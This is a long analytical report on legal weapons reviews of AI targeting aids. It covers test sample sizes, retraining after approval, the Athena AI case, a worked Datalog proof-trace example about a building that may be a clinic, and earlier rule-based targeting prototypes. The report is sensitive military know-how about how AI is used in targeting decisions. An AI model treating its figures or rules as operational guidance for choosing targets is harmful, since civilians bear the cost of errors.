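Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the Protocol does not define these terms. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a state reviewing a missile should consider its targeting sensor. Software that only passes its results to a person is harder to classify. Justin McClelland, an officer who conducted reviews for the British armed forces, proposed in 2003 that means of warfare include equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force.

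Buchan applies this definition to Israel's Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups. He concludes that both are means of warfare because they help staff find targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate would not need a review.

In an essay for the ICRC, Klonowska (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using four criteria. They are whether using the item could lead to violations of international law, whether it is integral to important military decisions such as targeting, whether it interprets or filters information instead of simply displaying it, and whether the force intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities. Target recognition software would meet the third criterion, but the video feed it analyses would not. In her longer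 chapter, *Article 36* (2022), she uses a slightly different set and argues that states should not deploy an item that meets all four without carefully examining its legality.

The truck detector would need a review under either approach, but both are scholars' interpretations. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that the scope of "means" beyond weapons was "up for debate". According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so advisory software could go unreviewed unless officials treated it as an integral part of a weapon. The adviser in the strike review might then be the first lawyer to ask how often the detector is wrong.

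### What test evidence a reviewer can demand

Article 36 does not specify what evidence a reviewer should see, but the reviewer can withhold approval or attach conditions. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the system to stable environments or defensive purposes, or require direct human control. Like Boothby, he warns that good test results may reflect "more luck than judgement".

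For the truck detector, a reviewer could ask where the training images came from and how error rates vary with weather, terrain and type of vehicle. The reviewer could also ask how many of the detector's flags would be wrong given the mix of vehicles expected in the field, and whether an enemy could make a school bus look like a military transport.

The tests also have to be large enough. Suppose the reviewer wants the detector to wrongly flag no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, which would reduce the 198 false flags to about ten. If a test finds no errors among n civilian vehicles, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. The supplier would need to test about 3,000 civilian vehicles without an error. The vehicles would have to be different and in conditions like those in the field, so 3,000 pictures of the same 30 trucks would not be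 enough. If the reviewer wanted the same assurance for rain and for snow, the supplier would need 3,000 vehicles for each.

Test results can become conditions that people check in a strike review. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of those conditions. If the truck detector were approved only for dry weather, a rule could block any nomination it made in the rain, whatever the score.

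*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that testing a model by itself cannot show that a force will comply with IHL when it uses the model. Sarah Shoker formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. They point out that AI companies set most of their own safety tests for large language models, and that these tests do not cover IHL or military decision support. The companies mainly compare models or demonstrate what the models can do in controlled conditions, which reveals little about how officers will use them under pressure. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate each target from a list of 37,000.

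They therefore want states to test the whole arrangement before deployment, including the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work. Suppose analysts checking the truck detector's output catch 90 per cent of the false flags when they have ten minutes per vehicle, but only half when they have 20 seconds. About 20 civilian vehicles would remain on the list in the first case and 99 in the second, even though the detector's own test results would be the same in both.

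Shoker and Dorsey do not report an experiment of their own or propose a pass mark, but their case is persuasive because legal reviewers have to consider a system's normal or expected use. If a force plans to process 1,000 nominations a day, that pace is part of the expected use, and tests at a slower pace do not cover it.

A test can easily measure the wrong thing. The Pentagon reported that, in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this figure, and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre, which is behind the tool, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

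### When the model changes after approval

A review covers the system that existed at the time, but suppliers often update AI models. Buchan argues that a state must conduct a new review after a material change. Software that defends a country's own networks needs another review if it gains the ability to attack the enemy's, but a drone that only becomes lighter to save fuel does not. British policy requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, whereas Buchan does not think continuous review is necessary.

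Retraining is difficult to classify because the system may do the same job but make different mistakes. Suppose an update reduces the truck detector's false flags from 198 to 150, but the number of water tankers among them rises from 10 to 60. The new version could be much more dangerous to a town that depends on tankers for drinking water. The supplier's overall figure would not show this, so the reviewer needs results for each type of vehicle.

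In a University of Amsterdam (2026) interview, Klonowska says that engineers constantly update the interfaces, data and models, and that updated systems usually cannot be adequately tested. Her thesis describes software engineers already adjusting systems on the front line. This is a serious problem for the material change test, because nobody can tell whether retraining has materially changed a model's errors without testing the model again.

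A workable compromise would be to repeat the same tests on every new version and require a full legal review if any result falls outside limits the reviewer set in advance. Developers would have to keep the test images out of the training data, or the model could do well on them without improving in the field. This compromise would fit the three stages of review described in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, in which lawyers first inform the designers of the state's obligations, then determine whether the weapon is lawful before it is used, and finally monitor it in service.

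According to Buchan, a state that buys a weapon has to conduct its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another country's evaluation. The state should also review updates itself. The contract would need to prevent the supplier from changing the model without notice, and let the force keep using the approved version until it has tested the new one. An urgent fix for a dangerous fault would be harder to handle, since delay could also put civilians at risk. The force could stop using the affected function until it has tested the fix.

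### The Athena AI case

Australia's Athena AI shows how developers can consider legal requirements from the start. Devitt and Copeland (2022) write in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that Australia is committed to reviewing all new means and methods of warfare, and that its Defence Legal division is responsible for these reviews. When they wrote, the defence department had not adopted a governance framework specifically for AI, although its scientists had published a set of practical tools.

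*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small company developed Athena AI with military, legal and academic experts. The system looks for civilians and other non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator that a person or object cannot be targeted.

The work began with scenarios written by a former military legal officer about difficult decisions with limited intelligence. Academics, defence scientists and industry staff reviewed the scenarios, and the developers used them to design the interface and decide what rules the software needed. Lawyers, philosophers and specialists in human behaviour then considered in workshops how to express IHL and ROE in code. The workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the model's performance,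 changes in the law and advice from weapon review experts.

The team also keeps a table of ethical risks, listing the action needed for each, the person responsible and the due date. For every neural network, the type of learned model that Athena AI uses, the team can trace the training data and settings, the results on footage not used in training, and the standard it had to meet. A reviewer could use these records to compare an updated model with the approved one. A review every six months would not be enough alone if engineers retrained the model every week.

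Roberson and colleagues say that all the decision logic is visible to the user, including the probability of blast damage and the AI's confidence levels. This could help an operator check a damage calculation, but it would not explain why the neural network recognised one red cross and missed another.

The study shows that a company can turn legal requirements into software rules and keep detailed records of how it did so. It gives no error rates and does not test whether operators made better decisions with Athena AI. Testing and an independent evaluation of how people perform with it were still to come. Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and four of the other five authors worked for the research centre that helped design its legal and ethical support, so the study is largely the team's account of its own project.

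A system that warns about protected people also needs testing for missed warnings. If it recognises 95 out of 100 civilians, it gives no warning about the other five. An operator who treated the absence of a warning as permission to attack would reverse the presumption of civilian status.

Roberson and colleagues say the system was designed to pass an Article 36 review, but do not report that it has passed one. In a company fact sheet, Athena AI (2023) advertised its "forward planning for Article 36 reviews" to support links between sensors and weapons. According to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, Australia's main doctrine on targeting and the law of armed conflict does not establish what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation within seconds.

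*Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, a campaign article from TRANSCEND Media Service, reports that a US company has since bought Athena AI and that publicity material shows its software integrated into an armed autonomous ground vehicle. If so, the software's role has probably changed enough to require a new review under Buchan's test, even if it had already passed one as a warning system.

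## How do rules over a graph database produce an explanation?

A rule-based system stores the steps it took to reach a conclusion, or can rebuild them, so a lawyer can check each one.

In March 2023 an army patrol reported that Building 12 was a military storehouse. In May 2026 the health ministry listed the same building as a clinic. On 1 June 2026 a targeting system puts Building 12 on a list of candidates for nomination, and a set of rules determines whether it can be nominated.

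### Facts and their vocabulary

A graph database can store each fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. The subject and object are nodes, and the relation is the link between them.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| report_2023 | about | building_12 |
| report_2023 | records | military_store |
| report_2023 | dated | 4 March 2023 |
| report_2023 | from | army patrol |
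| report_2026 | about | building_12 |
| report_2026 | records | clinic |
| report_2026 | dated | 18 May 2026 |
| report_2026 | from | health ministry |
| building_12 | is a | candidate |
| building_12 | assessed on | 1 June 2026 |

These triples record only what each report contains, not what the building is. If a clerk had instead entered "Building 12 is a military store" and later overwritten it with "Building 12 is a clinic", the database would no longer show that the two sources disagreed.

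Each report needs a separate node because a plain triple cannot hold a date or a source. Ferilli, Bernasconi and Redavid list this among the weaknesses of RDF, the standard format for triples on the web, in *The GraphBRAIN Knowledge Graph Framework for XAI through Multistrategy Reasoning*. They prefer a labelled property graph, in which a single link from the building to "clinic" could carry the date and source as attributes. Neo4j, the database they use, is flexible because it accepts nodes and links of any kind, but it does not define what they mean.

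The meaning comes from an ontology, which defines the types of thing in the graph, the relations allowed between them and any constraints on them. For Building 12, the ontology classifies a clinic as a protected function and a military store as a military function. Whoever enters the patrol's report has to decide whether "store" meant an ammunition depot or a shop. If they record a grocer's shop as a military store, the error will affect every rule that uses that record.

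### Five rules

Datalog is a logic language for databases in which each rule is an if-then statement. In English, the rules for this case are:

1. **Protected function.** If any report about a building records a protected function, the building may be protected.
2. **Age of evidence.** If a report is no more than 30 days old on the assessment date, it is current.
3. **Military use.** If a current report about a building records a military function, there is evidence of military use.
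4. **Referral for protection.** If a candidate building may be protected, do not nominate it; refer it to a person.
5. **Referral for lack of evidence.** If there is no evidence of military use for a candidate building, do not nominate it; refer it to a person.

Oxford Semantic Technologies' *Reasoning*, the documentation for a commercial rule engine called RDFox, uses a notation in which rules 1 and 5 would look like this:

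```
MayBeProtected[?b] :- about[?r, ?b], records[?r, ?f], ProtectedFunction[?f] .

Refer[?b] :- Candidate[?b], NOT MilitaryUse[?b] .
```

The conclusion comes first, the symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The letters with question marks are variables that stand for any building, report or function.

The rules count a report of a protected function however old it is, but count a report of military use for only 30 days, to reflect the legal presumption of civilian status. The 30-day limit is a policy choice that somebody has to defend. It may be too short for a concrete bunker and too long for a rented warehouse, which can change hands in a day.

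Rule 2 uses a recorded assessment date because RDFox does not allow rules to use the current time. As a result, anyone who reruns the rules on the same facts gets the same answer. But if nobody updates the assessment date, a report that was 14 days old on 1 June will still count as 14 days old in August.

### Running the rules

The engine finds facts that match a rule's conditions, adds the rule's conclusion to the database as a new fact, and then checks whether that fact allows another rule to apply. It repeats this until no new facts follow. The order in which it tries the rules does not affect the final result.

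On the first pass, rule 1 matches the ministry's report, so Building 12 may be protected. Rule 2 marks that report as current because it is 14 days old. The patrol's report is more than three years old, so rule 2 does not apply to it. On the next pass, the engine searches for a current report of a military function and finds none, because the ministry's report records a clinic and the patrol's report of a military store isn't current.

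Only now can the engine apply rule 5. It has to finish searching for evidence of military use before it can conclude that there is none. Logicians call this ordering stratification. Rules 4 and 5 then both lead to the same conclusion, and the system can print its reasons:

```
DO NOT NOMINATE; REFER: Building 12     (assessed 1 June 2026)

By rule 4:
  Building 12 is a candidate              targeting system, 1 June 2026
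  Building 12 may be protected, by rule 1:
    report_2026 is about Building 12      health ministry, 18 May 2026
    report_2026 records a clinic          health ministry, 18 May 2026
    a clinic is a protected function      ontology, 2 February 2026

By rule 5:
  Building 12 is a candidate              targeting system, 1 June 2026
  No evidence of military use. Nearest match:
    report_2023 records a military store  army patrol, 4 March 2023
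    not current under rule 2              limit: 30 days
```

This is a proof trace. In *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog*, Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2019) define its formal version as a tree with the conclusion at the root, one application of a rule at each branching, and a fact that someone supplied at every leaf. RDFox prints a shorter version that lists the rules and variable values and marks each supplied fact "EXPLICIT". The sources and dates above would come from the report nodes.

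Finding the "nearest match" under rule 5 takes extra work. A normal proof lists the facts that made a rule apply, but rule 5 applied because something was missing. To find the old patrol report, the software has to try to prove military use and show where the attempt failed. Zhao and colleagues use failed proofs this way, with the user guiding the search, to help programmers find out why an expected result is missing.

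Ferilli and colleagues use "explanation" only for an account of the steps a system actually took. A post-hoc explanation reconstructs steps that could have led to the output, and it can be sensible but wrong. A proof trace meets their standard, so it is highly faithful.

A faithful trace can be incomplete. RDFox can print every proof of a conclusion or only a shortest one, but its graphical display always shows only a shortest proof. A lawyer who saw only the proof from rule 4 might resolve the question about the clinic and assume that the building was clear, without learning that the evidence of military use was three years old. For a strike review, the system should display every independent reason for a referral.

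A trace can also be too long to read easily. The one for Building 12 fits on a screen, but Zhao and colleagues found proofs more than 200 levels deep in software that analyses computer programs. Their system lets the user open a proof a few levels at a time. It stores only brief notes about each conclusion and rebuilds the proof on request. In their tests, this method increased running time by 27 per cent and memory use by 45 per cent on average. If the facts change after the commander decides, the rebuilt proof may not match the one that existed then, so the force should save the full trace at the time of the decision.

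### When a fact changes

Suppose an analyst discovers that the ministry used an outdated street plan and that its clinic is really in Building 21. The analyst removes the link between the ministry's report and Building 12 and adds a link to Building 21.

Many Datalog systems work out all the consequences of their facts in advance to answer queries quickly. When a link is removed from the graph, every conclusion that relied on it becomes suspect. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) describes a standard method called Delete/Rederive, which deletes everything that depended on the removed link, then restores whatever still has another proof.

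For Building 12, the engine deletes the conclusion that the building may be protected, along with the referral that depended on it. It then checks whether the referral follows in some other way, finds that it does under rule 5, and restores it. The rerun gives the same answer, "do not nominate; refer", but the trace now contains only the part under rule 5. Rule 1 also marks Building 21 as possibly protected, which would not have happened if the analyst had simply deleted the ministry's report.

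A second method keeps a count of the proofs for each conclusion. The referral had two proofs, from rules 4 and 5, and the correction removes one, so the referral stays. The conclusion that Building 12 may be protected had only one proof and loses it, so the engine deletes the conclusion. Counting is simple and fast, but it doesn't work for recursive rules, whose conclusions can feed back into the same rule. An example is the rule that if one place is inside a second, and the second is inside a third, then the first is inside the third. Hu and colleagues combine counting with Delete/Rederive to handle both recursive and nonrecursive rules.

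*A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) reports that deleting facts often takes much longer in practice than adding them. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the work needed to derive the original conclusions grows linearly with the number of facts, but the work needed to check which conclusions survive a deletion grows with the square of that number. A targeting display should therefore mark conclusions as out of date until the engine has finished, or users may act on one that has lost its support.

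Adding a fact can also remove a conclusion. If another patrol reports on 28 May that Building 12 is a military store, rule 3 produces evidence of military use. Rule 5 then no longer applies, and rule 4 doesn't apply either because the clinic has moved to Building 21, so the referral disappears. None of the five rules can produce an approval, so the result means only that these rules produced no reason to stop. A person still has to conduct the strike review.

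### When a record is missing

Rule 5 depends on missing evidence, but it does so safely, because a gap in the records sends the case to a person. The danger comes from a rule that works in the opposite direction:

*If there is evidence of military use and no record of civilians, the building may go forward.*

Many logic systems make what Ferilli and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the database does not record as false. This is reasonable for a complete list, such as a company's payroll. In an example from RDFox's documentation, a rule classifies Bob as an outside contractor because the database shows that he works for the company but has no record of him as an employee. The documentation describes this negation as "absence of information", since Bob may be an employee whose record nobody has entered.

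Records of civilians are rarely as complete as a payroll. Suppose a town has 1,000 buildings, and staff have checked 300 of them and found civilians in 240. The 60 buildings where they found no civilians would satisfy the civilian condition in the dangerous rule, but so would the 700 they never checked. If civilians are equally common in the unchecked buildings, 560 of those buildings contain civilians, which is about three-quarters of the 760 that satisfy the condition. The trace would correctly show "no record of civilians" for all 760.

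The remedy is to record each check as a fact, with a date, a method and a result. The system can then distinguish "a team looked on 30 May and saw nobody" from "nobody looked". RDFox's documentation includes a rule that flags any person without a recorded date of birth. A similar rule could flag any candidate building without a recent civilian check. RDFox would still answer queries as before, so another rule has to turn the flag into a referral.

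Even a recorded check can be incomplete, because cameras cannot see indoors. The ontology should have separate entries for "searched the rooms" and "watched the street", so that a rule can require the stronger check, a search of the rooms.

### Exceptions and priorities

Legal rules often have exceptions, and those exceptions can have exceptions. A clinic is protected, but it can lose its protection if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Normally, it loses protection only after the attacker has given a warning that was ignored.

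Datalog can express an exception with negation. RDFox's documentation uses the standard example that birds fly unless they are penguins. If the database records only that Tweety is a bird, the engine infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion when someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, staff could write a rule that allows a building with evidence of military use to go forward for strike review unless it might be protected.

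The word "unless" gives the rule that blocks a building priority over the rule that lets it go forward. Without it, a building with both a clinic and a military store would match both rules. Basic Datalog doesn't rank rules, so the database would contain both conclusions, and the outcome would depend on which one the display happened to show.

Writing every priority as an exception becomes difficult as the rules multiply. An alternative is to rank the rules and let the higher one prevail. Under existing legal principles, an order from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, a later order overrides an earlier one, and a specific order overrides a general one. But these principles can conflict. If a headquarters issued a general order in January and a subordinate unit issued a specific one in May, the January order prevails by authority, but the May order prevails by date and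 specificity. The ranking needs approval from someone with legal authority and should not be left to a programmer choosing a number. The trace should show both the rule that prevailed and the rule it overrode.

RDFox can catch some mistakes in the rules, such as circular negation. Suppose one rule classifies a building as civilian unless it is military, and another classifies it as military unless it is civilian. Each conclusion depends on the absence of the other, so the engine cannot establish either one first, and RDFox rejects the rules. The rule writers then have to choose a default, which the legal presumption indicates should be civilian. RDFox would also accept a military default, because it checks only the rules' logical structure.

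### Facts that are partly certain

So far every fact has been either in the database or missing from it, but analysts are often less sure. Annotated logic lets them attach bounds to each fact to express that uncertainty. *PyReason* (Aditya, Mukherji and colleagues, 2023) presents open-source software for this logic, developed at Arizona State University with some US Army funding.

In PyReason, each fact has an interval between 0 and 1. The interval [1, 1] means true, [0, 0] means false, and [0, 1] means unknown. A fact with the interval [0.6, 0.8] has support of at least 0.6 and at most 0.8.

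Intervals handle missing records better. If nobody has checked Building 12, "civilians are present" stays at [0, 1]. To negate a fact, the software subtracts both bounds from 1 and swaps them, so "no civilians are present" is also [0, 1]. A rule that required a lower bound of 0.8 for "no civilians are present" would fail. If a search of the rooms narrowed "civilians are present" to [0, 0.2], its negation would become [0.8, 1] and the rule would succeed.

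Now take the patrol's report of 28 May. The analyst is fairly confident that it describes the right building and holds that fact at [0.9, 1.0]. The patrol saw crates but not their contents, so the analyst holds "the building is a military store" at [0.6, 0.8]. Rule 3 needs both facts. If it takes the minimum of each bound, the result is:

lower bound = min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.6

upper bound = min(1.0, 0.8) = 0.8

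The evidence of military use is therefore rated [0.6, 0.8]. If the force requires a lower bound of 0.8, the evidence does not meet the requirement, and rule 5 refers the building to a person. The upper bound of 0.8 does not change this, because it is only the highest strength the evidence could have.

The minimum is one of several functions that PyReason allows. The product multiplies the bounds. The Łukasiewicz function, named after a Polish logician, adds them and subtracts 1, with a floor of zero. The average is also available. The choice matters more as a proof gets longer:

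| Function | Building 12 | Lower bound for ten facts, each at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.9 |
| Product | [0.54, 0.8] | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | [0.5, 0.8] | 0 |
| Average | [0.75, 0.9] | 0.9 |

All four functions give Building 12 a value below the threshold of 0.8. The average would pass if the threshold were 0.7, and the minimum would also pass at 0.55. A force could therefore change the outcome without new evidence by choosing another function or threshold.

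The right function depends on what the numbers mean. If they are probabilities, the minimum is the best possible case, because two facts cannot both be true more often than the less likely one is. The product is correct if the facts are independent. The Łukasiewicz result is the worst possible case, so it is all the force can count on if it doesn't know how the facts are related. In the ten-fact example, the minimum is 0.9, even though the probability that all ten facts are true could be zero. If the numbers grade the quality of the evidence, the minimum may be a sensible choice, on the view that a case is only as strong as its weakest piece of evidence, but then 0.6 does not mean a 60 per cent chance.

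The threshold needs its own justification. Testers could check how many buildings in past cases really had a military use when the system gave that claim a lower bound of at least 0.8. Someone with authority would then have to decide whether the error rate was acceptable. The same threshold should not apply to every rule. If a ministry list supports "this building is a clinic" at only [0.3, 0.6], that is still a good reason to refer the case, but a threshold of 0.8 in rule 1 would exclude this evidence.

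Contradictions raise a similar problem. If one source puts "Building 12 is a clinic" at [0.9, 1.0] and another puts it at [0, 0.1], the intervals do not overlap, and PyReason reports the conflict and where it arose. It can optionally reset the fact to [0, 1] and keep it there for the rest of the run. This stops the contradiction from spreading, but it can also remove a protection. If the referral rule requires a lower bound of at least 0.3 for "clinic", the reset lowers that bound to zero and the rule no longer applies. In a targeting system, a conflict over protected status should trigger a referral directly.

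### A valid trace from a false fact

Logic guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the facts and the rules. Zhao and colleagues note that an unexpected result can come from faulty data or faulty rules. A trace helps locate the fault, because a reader who finds nothing wrong with the rules can then check the facts at the leaves of the trace.

The leaves are harder to check when a learned model supplied them. *Machine Learning Model Integration with Open World Temporal Logic for Process Automation* (Aditya, Leiva and colleagues, 2025) shows how to connect such models to PyReason. If the model's score passes a threshold, the software adds a fact to the graph. Engineers can keep the score as a bound or replace it with a fixed "snap value". In the paper's welding example, a model detects gaps in welds and the rules trigger a repair. The printed trace lists each detected gap with the bounds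 [1.0, 1.0] and omits the model's score.

Suppose the same arrangement is used for Building 12, with an image classifier in place of the patrol of 28 May. On 30 May the classifier gives a drone picture a score of 0.83 for "ammunition crates". This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the software applies the snap value of 1 and adds a report of a military store to the graph, with bounds of [1.0, 1.0]. Because the report is current, it counts as evidence of military use under rule 3, and the referral under rule 5 disappears. Every step is valid even though the classifier has misidentified the crates, which contain bottled water.

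Keeping the original score would not have changed the outcome, since 0.83 also exceeds the required lower bound of 0.8. If the crate detector's flags were correct only 32 per cent of the time, like the earlier truck detector's, a more accurate lower bound would be about 0.3, and rule 5 would refer the building.

The trace can hide how reliable a fact is, because RDFox's label "EXPLICIT" means only that the fact was loaded and not derived. A nurse's eyewitness account, a line from a three-year-old spreadsheet and a classifier's guess would all get the same label.

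Provenance can repair part of this. The graph could store the picture, the version of the model, its score, the threshold and the name of anyone who checked the result. With those records, staff can do several useful things:

- An adviser can see that the evidence of military use comes from a single picture that no person has examined.
- A rule can refuse to treat a model's output as evidence of military use until a person or an independent source has confirmed it.
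- If engineers later discover that version 4 of the classifier mistakes water crates for ammunition, they can find every fact that version 4 supplied and remove them all. The engine then withdraws the conclusions that depended on them, and Building 12 goes back to a person.

These repairs work only if someone suspects an error or the rules require confirmation in advance. Provenance would not show what was in the crates, or why the classifier labeled them as ammunition, which is a question about learned models. Two reports will also look independent if the ministry and an aid agency both copied their lists from the same old map and nobody recorded the copying.

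### Answering questions from a graph

Lawyers and analysts would not normally read triples or Datalog. The Dutch tax administration offers a civil precedent for turning a graph into answers its staff can use. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype for the system that calculates interest on late tax. Specialists write the tax rules in a controlled form of Dutch that both lawyers and software can interpret. The prototype copies the rules, the data and the links between them into a Neo4j graph.

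Users choose from prepared questions that differ by job. The experts who write the rules can ask whether the system uses every variable and whether it can produce every output from the available input. If it cannot calculate the start date of an interest period, for example, the prototype names the missing variable in text, lists all the variables in a table, and draws the connections.

Legal support staff, who deal with taxpayers, can ask what information the system used, which rules it applied and why it reached a decision. When a taxpayer asks why they owe interest, the employee sees the rule about late payment, a link to the law, the conditions the case met and a diagram of how those conditions led to the decision.

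An equivalent for Building 12 would let the targeting analyst ask which reports are out of date. The legal adviser could ask why the system referred the building and which order or law each rule came from. Both would use the same graph, so their answers would stay consistent.

The Dutch prototype answers "what" and "why" but not "what if" or "why not", because the graph shows the relations in a decision but cannot recalculate it. It also cannot check whether two conditions in the rules contradict each other. These gaps would matter a great deal in a strike review. Asking "What if the clinic is really in Building 21?" changed the trace for Building 12, and only a rule engine that could rerun the case could answer that question. Zuurmond and colleagues suggest a live connection between the graph and the decision system as future work.

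They report no test of whether staff understood the answers or caught more mistakes with them. The comparison with tax also has a limit that better software would not remove. A taxpayer who receives the explanation can point out a wrong payment date, and the office can correct it. The people inside Building 12 will never see the trace, so the force has to find any false facts itself.

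## Which rule-based targeting systems have been proposed or built?

Defence researchers have been writing rules for choosing targets and weapons since at least 1990. Most of the published results are designs, simulations and prototypes, and none of the accounts described here reports a system whose rules approved or stopped a real strike. Armed forces may have classified systems that go further.

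### The early proposals

*A Rule-Based Weapon Suggestion System for Shipboard Three Dimensional Defense* (Weng, 1990) describes a system that advises a warship's weapons officer. Weng, a Taiwanese naval lieutenant at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wanted to shorten the time an officer needs to choose a weapon when aircraft, ships and submarines approach together. Radar, sonar, lookouts and a receiver for radio emissions supply each contact's speed, range and bearing, and another device checks for a friendly identification signal. The rules classify the contact, rank it by threat and suggest a weapon that can reach it. The officer has to agree before the weapon is assigned.

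The rule for identity is easy to read. If the system detects a contact that does not return a known US or allied signal, the contact is a foe. An airliner would therefore be a foe, and so would a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The ranking formula does nothing to correct this:

threat value = speed + 2500 / (range + 0.01) + bearing / 1000

With speed in knots and range in miles, an airliner 10 miles away flying at 450 knots scores about 700, and an attack jet 25 miles away flying at 500 knots scores about 600. The system would therefore rank the airliner as the greater threat. Two years before Weng's thesis, the crew of the USS Vincennes had mistaken an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

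Anyone who reads Weng's identity rule can see the dangerous default, which would be much harder to find in a learned model, but someone has to read the rule before the ship sails. Weng's three simulated cases involved only hostile targets, so they could not show how often the system would suggest firing at a civilian one. The functions Weng lists for the system are mainly about saving time and reducing human error, and they do not include explaining its suggestions.

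In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an "ethical governor" with US Army funding. Before an autonomous robot could fire, this software used the robot's information about the scene to check the proposed attack against constraints that people had written from the law of war and the ROE. It allowed the attack only if the attack broke no prohibition and an order required it. In one simulated mission, an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a constraint protected such sites.

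When the governor refuses an attack, the constraint that the attack would have broken serves as the explanation. But Arkin demonstrated the governor only in simulation, where the scenario specified who was a fighter.

### The obstacles in 2007

Smart's *Rule-Based Intelligence on the Semantic Web* (2007) reviewed what rules and ontologies could do for armed forces. The Semantic Web was a plan to publish data in forms that software could interpret. Smart, a researcher at the University of Southampton, wrote the review for the British firm Detica. He found four obstacles but did not propose a targeting system.

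The first was the open-world assumption, under which software concludes nothing from a missing record. If an ontology divides all targets of terrorism into military and civilian ones, and the database does not record whether a certain building is military, the software can only answer "unknown". Smart called this a form of "decision paralysis" and suggested letting designers mark some data as complete, such as a train timetable. This works for timetables, but an army's records of civilians are patchy, so "unknown" is the safer answer there. Smart accepted that some situations call for this caution.

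The second obstacle was uncertainty, since the standard format for triples had no place to record how confident anyone was in the information. The intervals in PyReason, described in the previous section, now offer one solution. The third obstacle was speed. In one test that Smart cites, a reasoner took about 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, to process a single ontology. Loading the rules and facts in small batches cut this to about 800 seconds, which would still be far too slow for a strike review.

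The fourth obstacle was explanation. Smart wanted explanations in natural language and military vocabulary, with only as much detail as each reader needs to judge the conclusion. He also wanted the system to keep a full trace for later analysis and training. Finally, he wanted explanations to follow the logic that people in the field use.

That requirement can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose the system's rules require it to refer Building 12 to a person because a patrol report is 31 days old. A commander might reach the same conclusion by reasoning that the enemy has probably moved on. The commander would find that explanation natural, but it would not be the system's reason for the referral. A short summary is fine as long as the software takes it from the trace.

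Smart also describes a fighter cockpit project in which pilots had only seconds to decide on defensive measures and no time to read explanations, so the developers used the explanations for evaluation, debugging and training. He expected armed forces to use the technology to link data by about 2015, and thought that decision support might take until after 2020.

### Joining the facts together

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to the US Defense Department, has worked on the task that Smart thought would come first. *A Knowledge Model for Explainable Military AI*, an undated post on the blog of the consultancy Semantic Arts, describes the DIA Knowledge Model and the case for it made by Forrest Hare, a retired US Air Force targeting officer who works with the agency.

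The DIA model is an ontology for combining signals, images, public sources and other intelligence. The agency organises its existing data by who collected or produced it, and this data works best for things that stay still, such as buildings. Trucks are harder to track because an analyst who sees one in an image today may not know whether it is the one from yesterday's image, and its owners may be trying to hide it. The model therefore defines places and periods of time strictly enough for software to connect sightings from different sources. Hare says that without such definitions "the computer has no idea how to understand what's in our databases".

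Hare argues for explainability on the grounds that a commander must know why an intelligence team reached its conclusions, and that black boxes such as ChatGPT cannot explain this adequately. An ontology can help by keeping the links between a conclusion and its sources, but a person or a model must still determine whether two sightings show the same truck. The graph should record that match as a claim, like the reports about Building 12. The post describes a model that Hare was still building, and includes no results from its use and no rules for deciding what to attack.

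Other defence organisations have worked on shared vocabularies. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has published the Information Exchange Standard, an ontology for sharing facts about people, places and events across government. NATO adopted a common data model, JC3IEDM, so that one country's command system could read another's reports. Like the DIA model, these help different systems interpret a report in the same way, but they do not determine what a commander may do about it.

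A research team at the US Army War College has proposed "axiomatic AI" for planning, not targeting, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). Staff officers would ask for information, and the system would retrieve it from doctrine, technical manuals, logistics databases and the unit's current picture of the battlefield. It would then apply formal logic to produce planning documents whose sources the staff could check, and commanders would still make the decisions.

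The team reports no fielded system and no test of the concept, and is still looking for ways to try it in operational settings. It says that the most advanced language models invented facts and mixed doctrine with commentary when it tested them, but it gives no error rates. It also takes the willingness of Onebrief, a software company, to participate as a sign that the concept is technically feasible. Onebrief already works inside the Army's data environment, so its help would solve the problem of access to the databases, but it would not show that logic can turn them into useful plans.

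Nor would retrieving "verified facts" prevent a mistake like the Belgrade embassy bombing if the records themselves were wrong.

### Rules that stop or flag an action

*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a prototype that comes closer to encoding ROE, although it defends computer networks and applies an organisation's own rules. When an automated defence agent detects an intrusion, it plans a response, such as deleting a file. REGARD receives the proposed action, its source and its target, and compares them with rules in a graph database. The design sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need a person's confirmation, and those it must never take.

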